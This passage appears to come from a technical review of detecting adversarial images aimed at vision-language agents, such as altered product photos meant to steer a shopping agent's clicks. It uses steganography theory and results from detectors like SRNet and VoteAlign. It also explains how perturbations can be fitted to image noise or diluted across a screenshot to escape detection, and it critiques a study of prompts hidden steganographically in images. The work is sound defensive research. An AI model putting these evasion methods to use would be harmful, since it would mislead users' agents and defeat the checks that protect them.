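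*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies Cachin's measure to attacks on what an agent observes. In its simplest example, the agent starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, and must choose an action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state swaps the two frequencies, which the agent could notice over many rounds. A more careful attacker lies every time the rarer state occurs but only half the time the more common one does. The agent then sees both states as often as it should, so the relative entropy is zero, yet it is misled in two-thirds of the rounds. A perfectly concealed attack can therefore still do harm, because the attacker can change which response goes with which situation. For example, an attacker could give an expensive product in a shop a picture typical of cheap ones.

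### A small perturbation in random noise

Evidence adds up across pixel values as it does across images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the defender can subtract the picture's predictable content exactly, and the residual values are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The attacker raises or lowers every value by 1, a much smaller change than the 8 or 16 steps that most attacks on agents used.

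The relative entropy for a single value is 1² / (2 × 5²) = 0.02 nats. A detector that used only that value could therefore catch at most 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but a detector can use all 150,528 values in the image.

If the defender knows the pattern of the changes, the best score is the sum of the residual values, each multiplied by +1 where the attacker would raise it and by −1 where the attacker would lower it. This works because the changes all add up while the noise mostly cancels. If the defender doesn't know the pattern, a simpler score is the total energy, which is the sum of the squared residual values. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, gives the mean and variance needed to calculate how well this score performs.

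| | Detector knows the pattern | Detector measures total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without an attack | 0 | 3,763,200 |
| Standard deviation of the score | about 1,940 | about 13,717 |
| Average rise caused by the attack | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Separation | about 78 standard deviations | about 11 standard deviations |

The separation is the rise divided by the standard deviation. For n values, noise of standard deviation σ and changes of size c, it is c√n/σ for a detector that knows the pattern and c²√(n/2)/σ² for one that measures total energy. Both separations grow with the square root of n, and related arithmetic leads to the square root law for hidden messages. Halving the changes would reduce the first separation to 39 and the second to 2.7.

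Both detectors would be almost perfect here. The energy test is also nearly optimal if the signs of the changes look like coin flips to the defender, because for changes this small the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the squared values. But the energy test requires the defender to know the noise level precisely, since a camera with noise of 5.1 instead of 5 would raise the energy by as much as the attack.

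### Changes fitted to the noise

The energy calculation assumes that the attacker picks the changes without looking at the noise. A seller who has the original photo can look at the noise first, then lower residual values more often where they are high and raise them more often where they are low. This offsets the energy that the changes would otherwise add.

Smirnov proves that an attacker can choose the direction of every change so that the altered values are again independent draws from the original Gaussian distribution. No test then does better than guessing, even if the defender knows the attacker's strategy. This works for large images if every change is smaller than about 2.22/√(ln n) standard deviations, where n is the number of values. For 150,528 values and noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps, the limit is about 3.2 steps, so the attack with changes of 1 step could become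 undetectable.

Above about 4.5 steps, Smirnov's theorem guarantees that a reliable test exists. The test divides the number line into strips as wide as the change, with strip 0 centred on zero, and counts the values in the even-numbered strips. Ordinary noise falls in even strips slightly more often than in odd ones. Each change moves a value into a neighbouring strip, so an attack on every value reverses that excess. Smirnov proved that both thresholds hold as the number of values grows without limit, so they are only a guide for a picture of a given size.

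An adversary can hide a larger perturbation if only its overall length matters. *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) considers an adversary who sees Gaussian data and then chooses a vector of at least a certain length to add to it. The adversary can reverse the sign of every value, and the result is exactly as typical as the original. In the picture example, this allows a root-mean-square change of about 10 steps per value without detection. Any perturbation beyond roughly that length gives the altered data too much energy to look typical.

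This kind of complete concealment limits how far an attacker can shift a model's output, which is easiest to see in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. If all its weights have the same size, the model computes the same sum as the detector that is given the pattern. An attack aligned with the weights shifts the output by 78 times the standard deviation that noise normally causes. But if the altered noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise, the output keeps its usual distribution too, so the attacker can only move it within its usual range. Any larger shift leaves some evidence in the residual.

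### Dependence between pixels

These calculations also assume that the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at every other pixel. *Statistical Detection of LSB Matching Using Hypothesis Testing Theory* (Cogranne, Zitzmann and colleagues, 2012) uses this assumption to derive the best test for a type of steganography that changes pixel values by 1. When the noise is independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole image is the product of the ratios for single pixels. The paper also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the defender knows the mean and variance of each pixel, and that no pixel is dark or bright enough for its value to be cut off at the end of the scale.

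These assumptions do not hold for real photographs. Most cameras measure one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels. Resizing and JPEG compression mix neighbouring values further. El-Arsh and colleagues therefore use a model in which each part of an image depends on the parts around it.

Dependence between noise values can hurt or help the defender. As an extreme case, suppose the noise were identical within every block of two by two pixels. The picture would contain only a quarter as many independent noise values, and the energy test's separation would fall from 11 to 5.5. But another detector could compare the pixels within each block, where any difference would reveal a change. Detectors borrowed from steganalysis rely on a weaker form of this regularity when they predict a pixel from its neighbours.

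The noise level also varies within a picture and is higher in areas of fine texture. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 5 everywhere, the separation would still be 26 for the detector that is given the pattern, but only 1.2 for the energy test. Steganographers exploit such differences. *Image Steganography using Gaussian Markov Random Field Model* (2019) describes MiPOD, a method that sets the chance of changing each pixel to minimise the power of the best detector. By contrast, the pure white background of many product photos has no noise in which to hide a change. Every value is 255, so a single 254 may be suspicious unless the site's compression could have produced it.

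### A small picture on a large screen

A defender who tests an entire screenshot may dilute the evidence with unaltered pixels. Suppose an attacker has altered a 200 by 200 pixel thumbnail on a 1920 by 1080 screen, again changing each value by 1 step, and the whole screen has noise of standard deviation 5. The thumbnail has 120,000 values and the screen has 6,220,800, about 52 times as many.

The attack adds the same energy whether the test covers the thumbnail or the whole screen, but the whole screen contributes far more random variation. An energy test has a separation of 9.8 on the thumbnail alone and 1.36 on the whole screen, which is lower by a factor of √52, or about 7. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the thumbnail test would catch practically every attack and the whole-screen test about 17%. A detector given both the pattern and its position can ignore the rest of the screen without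 losing any separation.

The defender can avoid most of the dilution by testing each picture separately. That is easy if the page's code gives the position of every picture. An agent that works only from screenshots might cut the screen into squares of 200 by 200 pixels, which would require about 52 tests. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole screen near 1%, each test then needs a rate of about 0.02%. A separation of 9.8 is large enough for reliable detection even at that rate. However, if the thumbnail is split equally across four squares, each has a separation of only 2.45, and the chance that at least one raises an alarm drops to about 44%. Overlapping squares would help but would require more tests.

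Much of a real web page is plain background with little or no noise, so the dilution is usually smaller than in this calculation. Other photographs on the page still dilute the evidence, and a shop's results page may consist mostly of photographs.

### The choice of false-positive rate

For a given separation, the detection rate still depends on the threshold. Cogranne and colleagues derive a formula for it from the fact that a sum over very many pixels is approximately Gaussian. If an attack shifts the scores without changing their spread, the formula becomes

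detection rate = Φ(separation − z)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The threshold z, in standard deviations, is set so that ordinary images exceed it at the chosen false-positive rate. It is 1.64 for a rate of 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

| Separation | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (the whole-screen test above) | 39% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
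| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% | 24% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 97% | 90% |

At a separation of 3, a detector that catches 91% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate catches only 46% when that rate is lowered to 0.1%. A detection rate published at 5% false positives can therefore poorly predict how well the detector would work in an agent that examines hundreds of pictures a day and can tolerate few interruptions.

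The total variation bound does not show this drop. For a separation of 3, the total variation distance is about 0.87, so at a false-positive rate of 5% the bound allows a detection rate of just under 92%, close to what the best detector achieves. At 0.1% it still allows 87%, nearly twice the true maximum. The bound is exact only when the threshold lies where a score is equally likely to come from either kind of image, here at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. A defender who needs very few false alarms should calculate the detection rate at the required false-positive rate instead of relying on the distance.

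### Distributions that can only be sampled

All of these limits assume that the two distributions are known. Beneš and Böhme point out that Cachin's definition assumes the warden knows them, but a realistic steganalyst may not. Some common benchmarks assume even more knowledge. For example, the likelihood ratio test based on MiPOD uses the noise variance of the original image, which a screening system would have to estimate from the altered one.

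Nobody can list the probabilities of all natural images. A picture with 150,528 values has about 10 to the power of 362,500 possible versions, and even a collection of billions of photographs contains only a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every image a detector receives is new, so the defender has to estimate P₀(x) with a model that generalises from other images. P₁(x) is no easier to estimate, because known attacks may not resemble the next one.

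Cachin warned that the theory's value depends on how accurately the model describes real data. He gave the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a key as long as the message. The encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden in theory if ordinary messages are random bits too. But no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

A detector may fall well short of a calculated limit because it has learned the wrong regularities, or beat the limit if real images have a regularity that the model used to calculate it leaves out. Beneš and Böhme cite compatibility attacks, in which a steganalyst knows that the source could never have produced certain combinations of pixel values. Changing a single bit can then, in principle, make detection certain, however small the change looks in a Gaussian model.

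## Do the limits on hidden messages also limit attacks?

A larger picture can hide a longer message, but the length that can be hidden safely grows more slowly than the picture does. This rule mostly doesn't limit attacks on agents, because choosing which product an agent clicks takes only a few bits of information. A defender therefore can't rely on it to estimate how much harm a photo of a given size can do. The main obstacle for an attacker is that the model may respond too weakly to small changes.

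### The square root law

A hiding scheme is imperfect if its stego images differ statistically from cover images. With such a scheme, the payload that can be hidden at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Filler notes in a doctoral dissertation developing the theory that a cover four times as large holds a message only twice as long. If Alice can hide 10,000 bits in a one-megapixel photo at a risk she accepts, she can hide 20,000 in a four-megapixel one, so the payload per pixel falls from 0.01 bits to 0.005.

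Suppose the warden's score adds up a small contribution from every pixel. In a picture of n pixels, the random part of the score grows with √n, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. If Alice changes k pixels and each change moves the score by about the same amount, the separation (the total shift divided by the random variation) is proportional to k/√n. It stays constant if k grows with √n. If she instead changed a fixed share of the pixels, the separation would grow with √n, and the warden would almost always be right in a large enough picture.

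Relative entropy extends this argument to every possible detector. If Alice independently changes a small share β of the n pixels, the relative entropy is roughly nβ²I/2. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of pixel values shifts as she begins to make changes. The relative entropy stays fixed if β shrinks as 1/√n. Filler uses the Fisher information to rank hiding schemes, since a lower value lets Alice hide more bits per square root of the cover size.

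*The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes. Ker's lecture slides date the first proof of such a law to 2006. Filler, Ker and Fridrich then proved it for a single object in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). Their proof assumes that the cover is a stationary Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before it by the same rule throughout. It also assumes that Alice's changes are independent of one another.

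### Exceptions to the law

Some versions of the law allow a slightly larger payload. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, explain that Alice can safely alter about √n elements of a cover but convey about √n log n bits. The log n factor comes from her choice of which elements to change. With a suitable code, she can send 15 bits in a picture of 50,176 pixels by changing at most one pixel, and Bob can read them without the original. The picture has to reach Bob undisturbed, though, because noise would obscure which pixel she changed.

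The law does not apply if Alice can reproduce the distribution of cover images exactly. The payload can then grow in proportion to n without making detection any easier. Wang and Moulin calculate the capacity for this case in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Ryabko and Ryabko build perfectly secure schemes for sources with finite memory, where each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, and the survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) describes all practical schemes for digital media as imperfect.

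Alice may also gain by coordinating her changes. Sobers and colleagues cite work by Craver and Yu showing that if she carefully chooses which elements to overwrite, she can hide a payload proportional to n, even if the warden knows the cover distribution. An attacker also coordinates the changes in an adversarial perturbation by computing them together, so a proof that assumes independent changes does not directly cover them.

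A warden who is unsure of the noise level can be easier to evade. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, prove that Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to n in a noisy channel if the warden knows only a range for the noise level. Sobers and colleagues point to later work in which the warden measures the noise during quiet periods, which restores the square-root limit. A screening system that receives one photo from an unknown camera has no quiet period to measure.

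The law describes what the best detector can do, and Alice can sometimes hide far more from a poor one. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, therefore treat capacity as a property of both the channel and the detector. In one of their examples, the detector flags a string of bits if more than half of them are ones. For an odd length n, exactly half of all strings pass, so Alice can send n − 1 bits without raising an alarm.

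### Tests on images of different sizes

Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested the law on single images in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). They tried four steganalysis methods on a range of payloads and image sizes, and the results agreed closely with the law.

Neural networks have since replaced those methods, and the networks' results fit the law less well. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, cropped photos to several sizes, choosing each crop so that changes were about as easy to hide in it as in the whole photo. They hid messages with a method called S-UNIWARD, starting with 0.4 bits per pixel in pictures 256 pixels square. For pictures 512 pixels square, the law, with its logarithmic factor, gives 0.225 bits per pixel. If the law held for these detectors, a network called SID should have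 been equally accurate at both sizes, but it classified 69% of the smaller pictures correctly and 62% of the larger ones.

The researchers then adjusted the payloads by trial and error until another network, Yedroudj-Net, had an accuracy of 76% to 77% at each size. Multiplying their rates by the number of pixels gives these totals:

| Picture | Payload predicted by the law | Payload that gave equal accuracy |
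|---|---|---|
| 256 by 256 | 26,000 bits (starting point) | 26,000 bits |
| 512 by 512 | 59,000 bits | 84,000 bits |
| 1024 by 1024 | 131,000 bits | 303,000 bits |

The payload grew 3.2-fold with the first fourfold increase in pixels and 3.6-fold with the second, whereas the law predicts a little over twofold each time. Planolles and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the law's assumptions of very large images and independent pixels. The networks may also have missed much of the extra evidence in the larger images. El-Arsh and colleagues found a similar gap. They calculated the largest payload that would be safe against the best possible detector, and it was far below the payloads of practical hiding methods, perhaps because existing detectors are not as good as the best possible one.

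Unfamiliar image sizes also changed how often a detector flagged images. Planolles and colleagues trained a modified Yedroudj-Net on 512×512-pixel images. It flagged 81% of the stego images and 29% of the covers at 256×256 pixels, and 69% and 16% at 1024×1024. Its accuracy was about the same at both sizes, so the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone. Training on a mixture of sizes made accuracy more even across sizes, which would matter to a defender because a web page may contain anything from icons to full-width photographs.

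### How many bits an attack needs

We can measure an attack's payload by the number of outputs the attacker can choose from. Making a classifier produce one label out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Picking one of 32 clickable elements takes 5 bits. By comparison, a hidden message at 0.1 bits per pixel, a quarter of Planolles and colleagues' starting rate, contains about 5,000 bits in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

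Forcing a model to write an exact text takes more bits. If its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so a 33-token program like the one in Aichberger and colleagues' attack would take about 560 bits. That is still about a ninth of 5,000 bits, and predictable text would take fewer.

The number of bits a picture can hide seldom limits an attack. Alice could send Bob 10 bits by changing a single pixel by one step, which the noise in most photographs would hide almost perfectly. This works because they can agree on a code that gives the change a meaning. A seller has no such agreement with the agent's model, and the attacks on agents typically allowed changes of 8 or 16 steps to every value in a picture to convey only a handful of bits.

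The seller also has less freedom than Alice to spread the risk. Alice can divide one message among 100 pictures and make only tiny changes to each, but every photo the seller uses against an agent has to work by itself.

### Sensitivity and image size

A linear model shows how the change an attacker needs might depend on the size of the picture. This is an illustration with simplified assumptions, not a measurement of a real agent. Let the model's score be a weighted sum of n pixel values. All the weights have the same size, and their squares add up to a fixed total W², so each has size W/√n. If the attacker moves every value by c in the direction that raises the score, the total rise is

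n × c × W/√n = cW√n

To raise the score by a required amount S, the attacker needs c = S/(W√n), so quadrupling the number of values n halves the change needed. The energy detector's separation, c²√(n/2)/σ², becomes S²/(√2 W²σ²√n), which also falls as 1/√n.

The table assumes that an attack needs a change of 4 steps in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

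| Picture | Change needed | Rise in noise energy | Energy detector's separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 4 steps to every value | 64% | 176 |
| 448 by 448 | 2 steps to every value | 16% | 88 |
| 896 by 896 | 1 step to every value | 4% | 44 |
| 1792 by 1792 | 1 step to half of the values | 2% | 44 |

The separation stops falling in the last row because image files store whole numbers, so the attacker cannot change a value by half a step. Changing half of the values by a full step has the same effect on the model but adds more energy. For larger pictures, the number of changed values has to grow with √n, and the separation stays at 44. This matches the square root law, where √n changes keep the risk constant.

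A defender who knew the noise level exactly would catch the attack at every size in the table. In the largest picture, though, a 1% error in the estimated standard deviation would change the expected energy as much as the attack does. A detector that uses the pattern of the changes, which the defender could work out from the model's weights, does better, with a separation of about 310 at all four sizes. But its score is the model's own weighted sum, which also depends on the picture's content.

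Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a reason for keeping the sum of the squared weights fixed. Designers usually start training with random weights that are smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. Goodfellow and colleagues did not allow for this, so in their version an attack's effect grows with n instead of √n.

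For real networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues study the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation budget, the largest increase in error is about the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. They prove that this sum grows with √n in many common networks before training, including convolutional ones, which apply small filters across the image.

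To check trained networks, they enlarged the 32 by 32 pictures in CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels square by copying pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. The sum still grew with √n, and the networks became easier to attack. A separate test that shrank larger photographs showed much the same dependence on size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images, and with enough of this training the effect of size disappeared. Accuracy on unattacked images began to fall when the effect was nearly gone. Their experiments used small image classifiers, and the size tests limited changes to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The results support the square root as a tendency of networks with ordinary training, but they don't show how large a change would be needed to attack a current vision-language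 model.

The square-root relationship is between models with inputs of different sizes. Han and colleagues enlarged one picture within a screenshot, which left the model and its weights the same, so the relationship does not apply there.

Resizing limits how much an attacker can gain from a larger image, because n counts only the values that reach the model. Suppose a seller uploads a photo with 16 times as many pixels as the model will receive, and the software averages each block of 16 into one. Averaging divides the effect of each uploaded pixel by 16. The seller must therefore change every pixel by as much as in a photo of the size the model receives, so the extra pixels don't make the attack subtler.

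### Hidden messages without a decoder

The distinction between bits and sensitivity would matter less if a model could read Alice's messages without Bob's key. Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, claims that vision-language models can extract and follow text hidden by conventional steganography, even though nobody has given them a decoder. Pathade tested eight models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports these success rates:

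| What the picture contained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt in the last bits of selected pixel values | 18.9% |
| Prompt in the wave patterns that JPEG uses | 22.7% |
| Prompt hidden by a neural network | 31.8% |
| Prompt hidden by all three methods together | 24.3% |
| Prompt in the last bits, with a basic method | 6.3% |
| Visible text | 8.2% |
| Hidden harmless prompts, as a control | 2.1% |

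These results are weak evidence for the claim. The 18.9% method uses a secret key to choose the pixels, and a model without the key has no obvious way to find the message. The models also resize pictures, which mixes neighbouring values and scrambles their last bits. Yet Pathade reports that last-bit prompts succeeded 11.2% of the time after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling. A message in the last bits would be very unlikely to survive that, so something else probably caused many of the successes. One possible cause is the automated scoring, which looked for keywords and similarities in meaning.

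The neural network's result is more plausible, but the target models may be responding to adversarial perturbations rather than reading a message, because Pathade trained the network on features of those models. The size of the changes fits this explanation. Across the whole test, the reported image quality of 38.4 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 3 steps per value. Hiding a 60-character prompt in the last bits of a 256 by 256 colour picture would change only about 240 of its 196,608 values, by one step each. The energy of those changes (the sum of their squares) would be less than one seven-thousandth of the energy of the network's changes, although methods designed to survive processing need larger changes.

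Some of the paper's conclusions also conflict with its numbers. Pathade says the three methods work better together, but the combination did worse than the neural network alone. When people tried to tell altered pictures from originals, they were right 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%. The paper calls this no better than guessing and gives a p-value of 0.089, but the interval excludes 50% and implies a p-value of about 0.003. The paper also doesn't link to code or test images that others could use to check the results.

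A better control would be to hide random bits with the same method and strength as the prompts. If the models still appeared to follow the prompts just as often, the hidden text could not be the cause. The harmless prompts don't show whether it was, because a scorer looking for signs of a harmful instruction would rarely find them in answers to a harmless one, whether or not the model had read the hidden text.

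## How well do detectors find the attacks they were tested on?

Detectors usually find most attacks of the kinds they were designed to catch. In the best recent result, the detector in *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) missed one of 3,066 successful attacks on an image classifier and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary photographs. But the attackers in that test altered whole pictures and did not try to avoid detection, so the result is a poor guide to how often the detector would catch an altered product photo on an agent's screen.

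Older detectors come from steganalysis and examine only the pixels. Many newer ones also use a vision model's response to the picture.

### Counting patterns in the residual

The classic steganalysis detector filters out the picture's content, counts patterns in what is left, and passes the counts to a classifier. *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) describes a compact version called SPAM.

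The filter subtracts from each pixel the next one along. Four neighbouring pixels of 100, 102, 101 and 101 give the differences −2, 1 and 0. If someone raises the third pixel by 2, the differences become −2, −1 and 2. Subtraction removes the brightness of the scene but preserves the alteration. Pevný and colleagues found that the differences in about 10,700 greyscale photographs hardly depended on pixel brightness, except among very bright pixels. A detector can therefore work with 511 possible differences instead of 65,536 possible pairs of values. More elaborate filters gave no consistent improvement, probably because their averaging also distorts the small changes that the detector must detect.

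SPAM ignores differences outside the range −3 to 3, which leaves seven possible values. It then records how often each value follows each combination of the two before it, which takes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 numbers. It does this in eight directions, averaging the horizontal and vertical results into one set and the diagonal results into another. This gives 686 numbers, or features, for each image.

Changes that ignore the dependence between neighbouring pixels make some sequences of pixel differences more common and others rarer. The classifier learns these shifts in frequency from pairs of untouched and altered images.

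The Spatial Rich Model, from Fridrich and Kodovský's *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (2012), extends the idea to many filters, predicting each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways. Some of the resulting residuals are plain differences, while others are, for example, the smaller of a horizontal and a vertical difference. The method rounds every residual to one of a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring levels occurs. Rounding keeps the number of combinations manageable, since even five levels allow 5⁴ = 625 for one filter. The model's 34,671 features can pick up traces that a single filter would miss, but they take much longer to compute than SPAM's.

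*Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) introduced SRNet, a neural network that learns its own filters from examples. Networks that recognise objects often average neighbouring values in their early layers, because objects are still recognisable when slightly blurred. Averaging harms a detector, because a change of +1 next to a change of −1 averages to zero. SRNet therefore does no averaging in the front part of the network, where it computes residuals.

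### Early tests on image classifiers

Schöttle and colleagues tested their simple filter on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards a wrong answer while staying within the perturbation budget. The filter raised no false alarms on the 10,000 test digits. It detected none of the attacks at a budget of about 13/255, 53% at 26/255 and 98% at 38/255. They had expected detection to improve with the budget.

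Attacks on a network trained to resist them were harder to find, and at about 77/255 the filter caught only 5% of them. These attacks changed neighbouring pixels in similar ways, which kept the pixels closer to the filter's predictions. Making a model more robust may therefore also make the remaining attacks harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues used 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained a separate detector for each attack, which assumes that the defender knows the attacker's method. Against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes pixel values by the full budget in a single step, the Spatial Rich Model correctly classified 97.9% of attacked images and 97.6% of ordinary ones at a budget of 2/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest total change that works, was harder to detect. The Spatial Rich Model correctly classified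 90.9% of those attacked images and 88.1% of ordinary ones, and the figures for SPAM were 67.8% and 69.6%.

They improved these results by giving more weight to pixels that an attack would probably change. To find those pixels, they attacked each image themselves, usually towards 100 different labels. Against Carlini–Wagner, the weighted Spatial Rich Model correctly identified 93.4% of attacked images and 92.3% of ordinary ones. A screening system would need a lot of computation to run that many attacks on every image, and it would still wrongly flag about one in 13 ordinary images.

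Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the good results for the Spatial Rich Model. They trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and FGSM-attacked photographs, then tested them on four attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The middle detector in this table is a colour version of the Spatial Rich Model. The size of the change is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from Bonnet and colleagues' average distances.

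| Attack | Size of the change | Spatial Rich Model | Colour version | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.74 steps | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 0.22 steps | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.25 steps | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 0.48 steps | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

DDN, like Carlini–Wagner, is designed to keep the total change small. SRNet found all four attacks about equally often, although FGSM was the only attack in its training data. The changes were also tiny. A root-mean-square change of 0.22 steps means most pixel values did not change.

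Bonnet and colleagues suggest that their figures for the Spatial Rich Model are lower either because their attacks were finer or because they rounded the attacked images to whole numbers. The sizes of the attacks support the first explanation. Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack moved values by 2 steps, while Bonnet and colleagues strengthened theirs only until the classifier's answer changed, which required about a third of that movement. The thresholds also differ. Liu and colleagues detected 90.9% of Carlini–Wagner attacks with a false-positive rate of 11.9%, and a threshold strict enough to lower that rate to 5% would have caught fewer attacks.

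Detection accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the Spatial Rich Model on ImageNet photographs, half of them attacked, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The model was 99.7% accurate for PGD with a budget of about 8/255, but only 65.6% for DDN and 53.4% for SparseFool, which alters few pixels. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on another, many results were close to guessing.

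Chen and colleagues noticed that an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, which keeps it faint, tends to leave the classifier's top two labels almost equally probable. They built a detector from two networks, one that takes the picture as input and one that takes a measure of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's confidence. Its accuracy was 91.5% on DDN attacks and 98.3% on SparseFool. Removing the second network lowered accuracy on DDN to 76.2%, and removing the first instead lowered accuracy on Carlini–Wagner from 96.1% to 68.5%.

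Attacks on agents probably resemble the PGD case more than the DDN case. An attacker who wants to cause a click reliably has little reason to stop at the smallest change that can work, and most of the attacks on agents used budgets of 8/255 or more. Larger changes should give a pixel detector more to find, at least in the file as the attacker saved it, and should leave less uncertainty in the model's answer.

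### VoteAlign and the model's internal features

Wan and Yang's detector works inside CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions. The version they used processes a picture in 12 successive blocks, each of which summarizes the picture as 768 numbers. An attacker only needs the final answer to be wrong, and the changes that cause this may lead to combinations of summaries that ordinary photographs rarely produce.

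The detector feeds the summaries after blocks 4, 8 and 12 to three small scoring models. Two use all three summaries, and the third uses only the last. Wan and Yang trained the models on 8,000 pairs of original and PGD-attacked photographs. For two of the models, they put extra emphasis on the 1% of ordinary images with the highest scores, since those images determine how high a strict threshold must be.

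The detector rescales the three scores to a common range and averages them. Wan and Yang set the threshold for this average with 50,000 more ordinary photographs, using a rule that keeps the actual false-positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence if future images come from the same source. The detector raises an alarm only if an image's average is above the threshold and a separate linear classifier, using the same summaries, also labels the image an attack.

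This second check can remove some false alarms that a higher threshold could remove only by missing attacks. Suppose an ordinary photo scores 9 and an attacked one scores 8. Any threshold that clears the ordinary photo also clears the attacked one, but a classifier that weighs the summaries differently may clear only the ordinary photo. In ten repetitions with newly trained detectors, the check removed 62% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8.

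All the attacks had a budget of 3/255 and aimed to make CLIP give any wrong label. The main results for VoteAlign and five other detectors were:

| Detector | False alarms in 100,000 | PGD, 40 steps | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 53 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 0.3% |
| Feature Squeezing | 79 | 21.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| GeoLID | 96 | 22.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| CSR | 99 | 76.6% | 18.6% | 99.0% |
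| TTP | 89 | 95.6% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Apart from GeoLID, which uses how images cluster in CLIP's internal features, the other detectors measure how CLIP's response changes when the defender alters the picture. TTP adds a border, for instance, and CSR filters out some of the fine or coarse detail. Their results vary a lot with the attack. With the same attack budget, CSR found 99.0% of the images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but only 18.6% of those from APGD-DLR, a variant of PGD that measures the classifier's error differently.

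The comparison favours VoteAlign, because Wan and Yang trained it on thousands of attacks similar to those in the test. GeoLID learned from 256 pairs, and the other four detectors in the table were not trained on attacks. But the number of examples is not the main reason for VoteAlign's lead over GeoLID, since with only 256 training pairs VoteAlign still detected 99.7% of the 3,066 attacks, missing about 10.

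Much of the success seems to come from CLIP's internal features rather than from the voting. When Wan and Yang chose thresholds afterwards so that each detector raised at most 30 false alarms, the linear classifier alone missed 0.9 attacks on average and the full detector missed 1.7. A weighted sum of these features is apparently enough to separate attacks of this kind from ordinary photographs almost perfectly.

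The measured error rates are fairly precise for this source of images. With 27 false alarms in 100,000, the true rate is below 0.037% at 95% confidence. However, Wan and Yang had used the same test images in earlier reports, so their design choices are a little more likely to suit those particular images. They also tested the detector on three other image collections, where it found every successful attack.

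If CLIP is already processing the picture, VoteAlign adds only 2.6 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so speed would not prevent an agent from using a similar method on every picture it processes.

### Comparing a picture with general descriptions

A detector can also use only CLIP's outputs, by measuring how well a picture matches many short texts. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) used 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. An ordinary photograph of a ship should match related descriptions to a similar degree. An attack that pushes the picture towards one wrong label may disturb that pattern, even if the model gives the wrong label with high confidence.

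The researchers condense the 70 matches into 43 features. These record how strongly the image matches each category, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how far the pattern departs from that of ordinary images. Two features measure how much CLIP's response changes when the researchers slightly shift, blur or recolour the image. A small neural network turns the features into a score.

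Vashagh and Razavi-Far mostly report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. They tried five attacks on three collections of small images, with three versions of CLIP. The attacks that limit the change in each pixel value had budgets of about 8/255 or 10/255. One attack bends the picture slightly instead of changing its pixel values directly.

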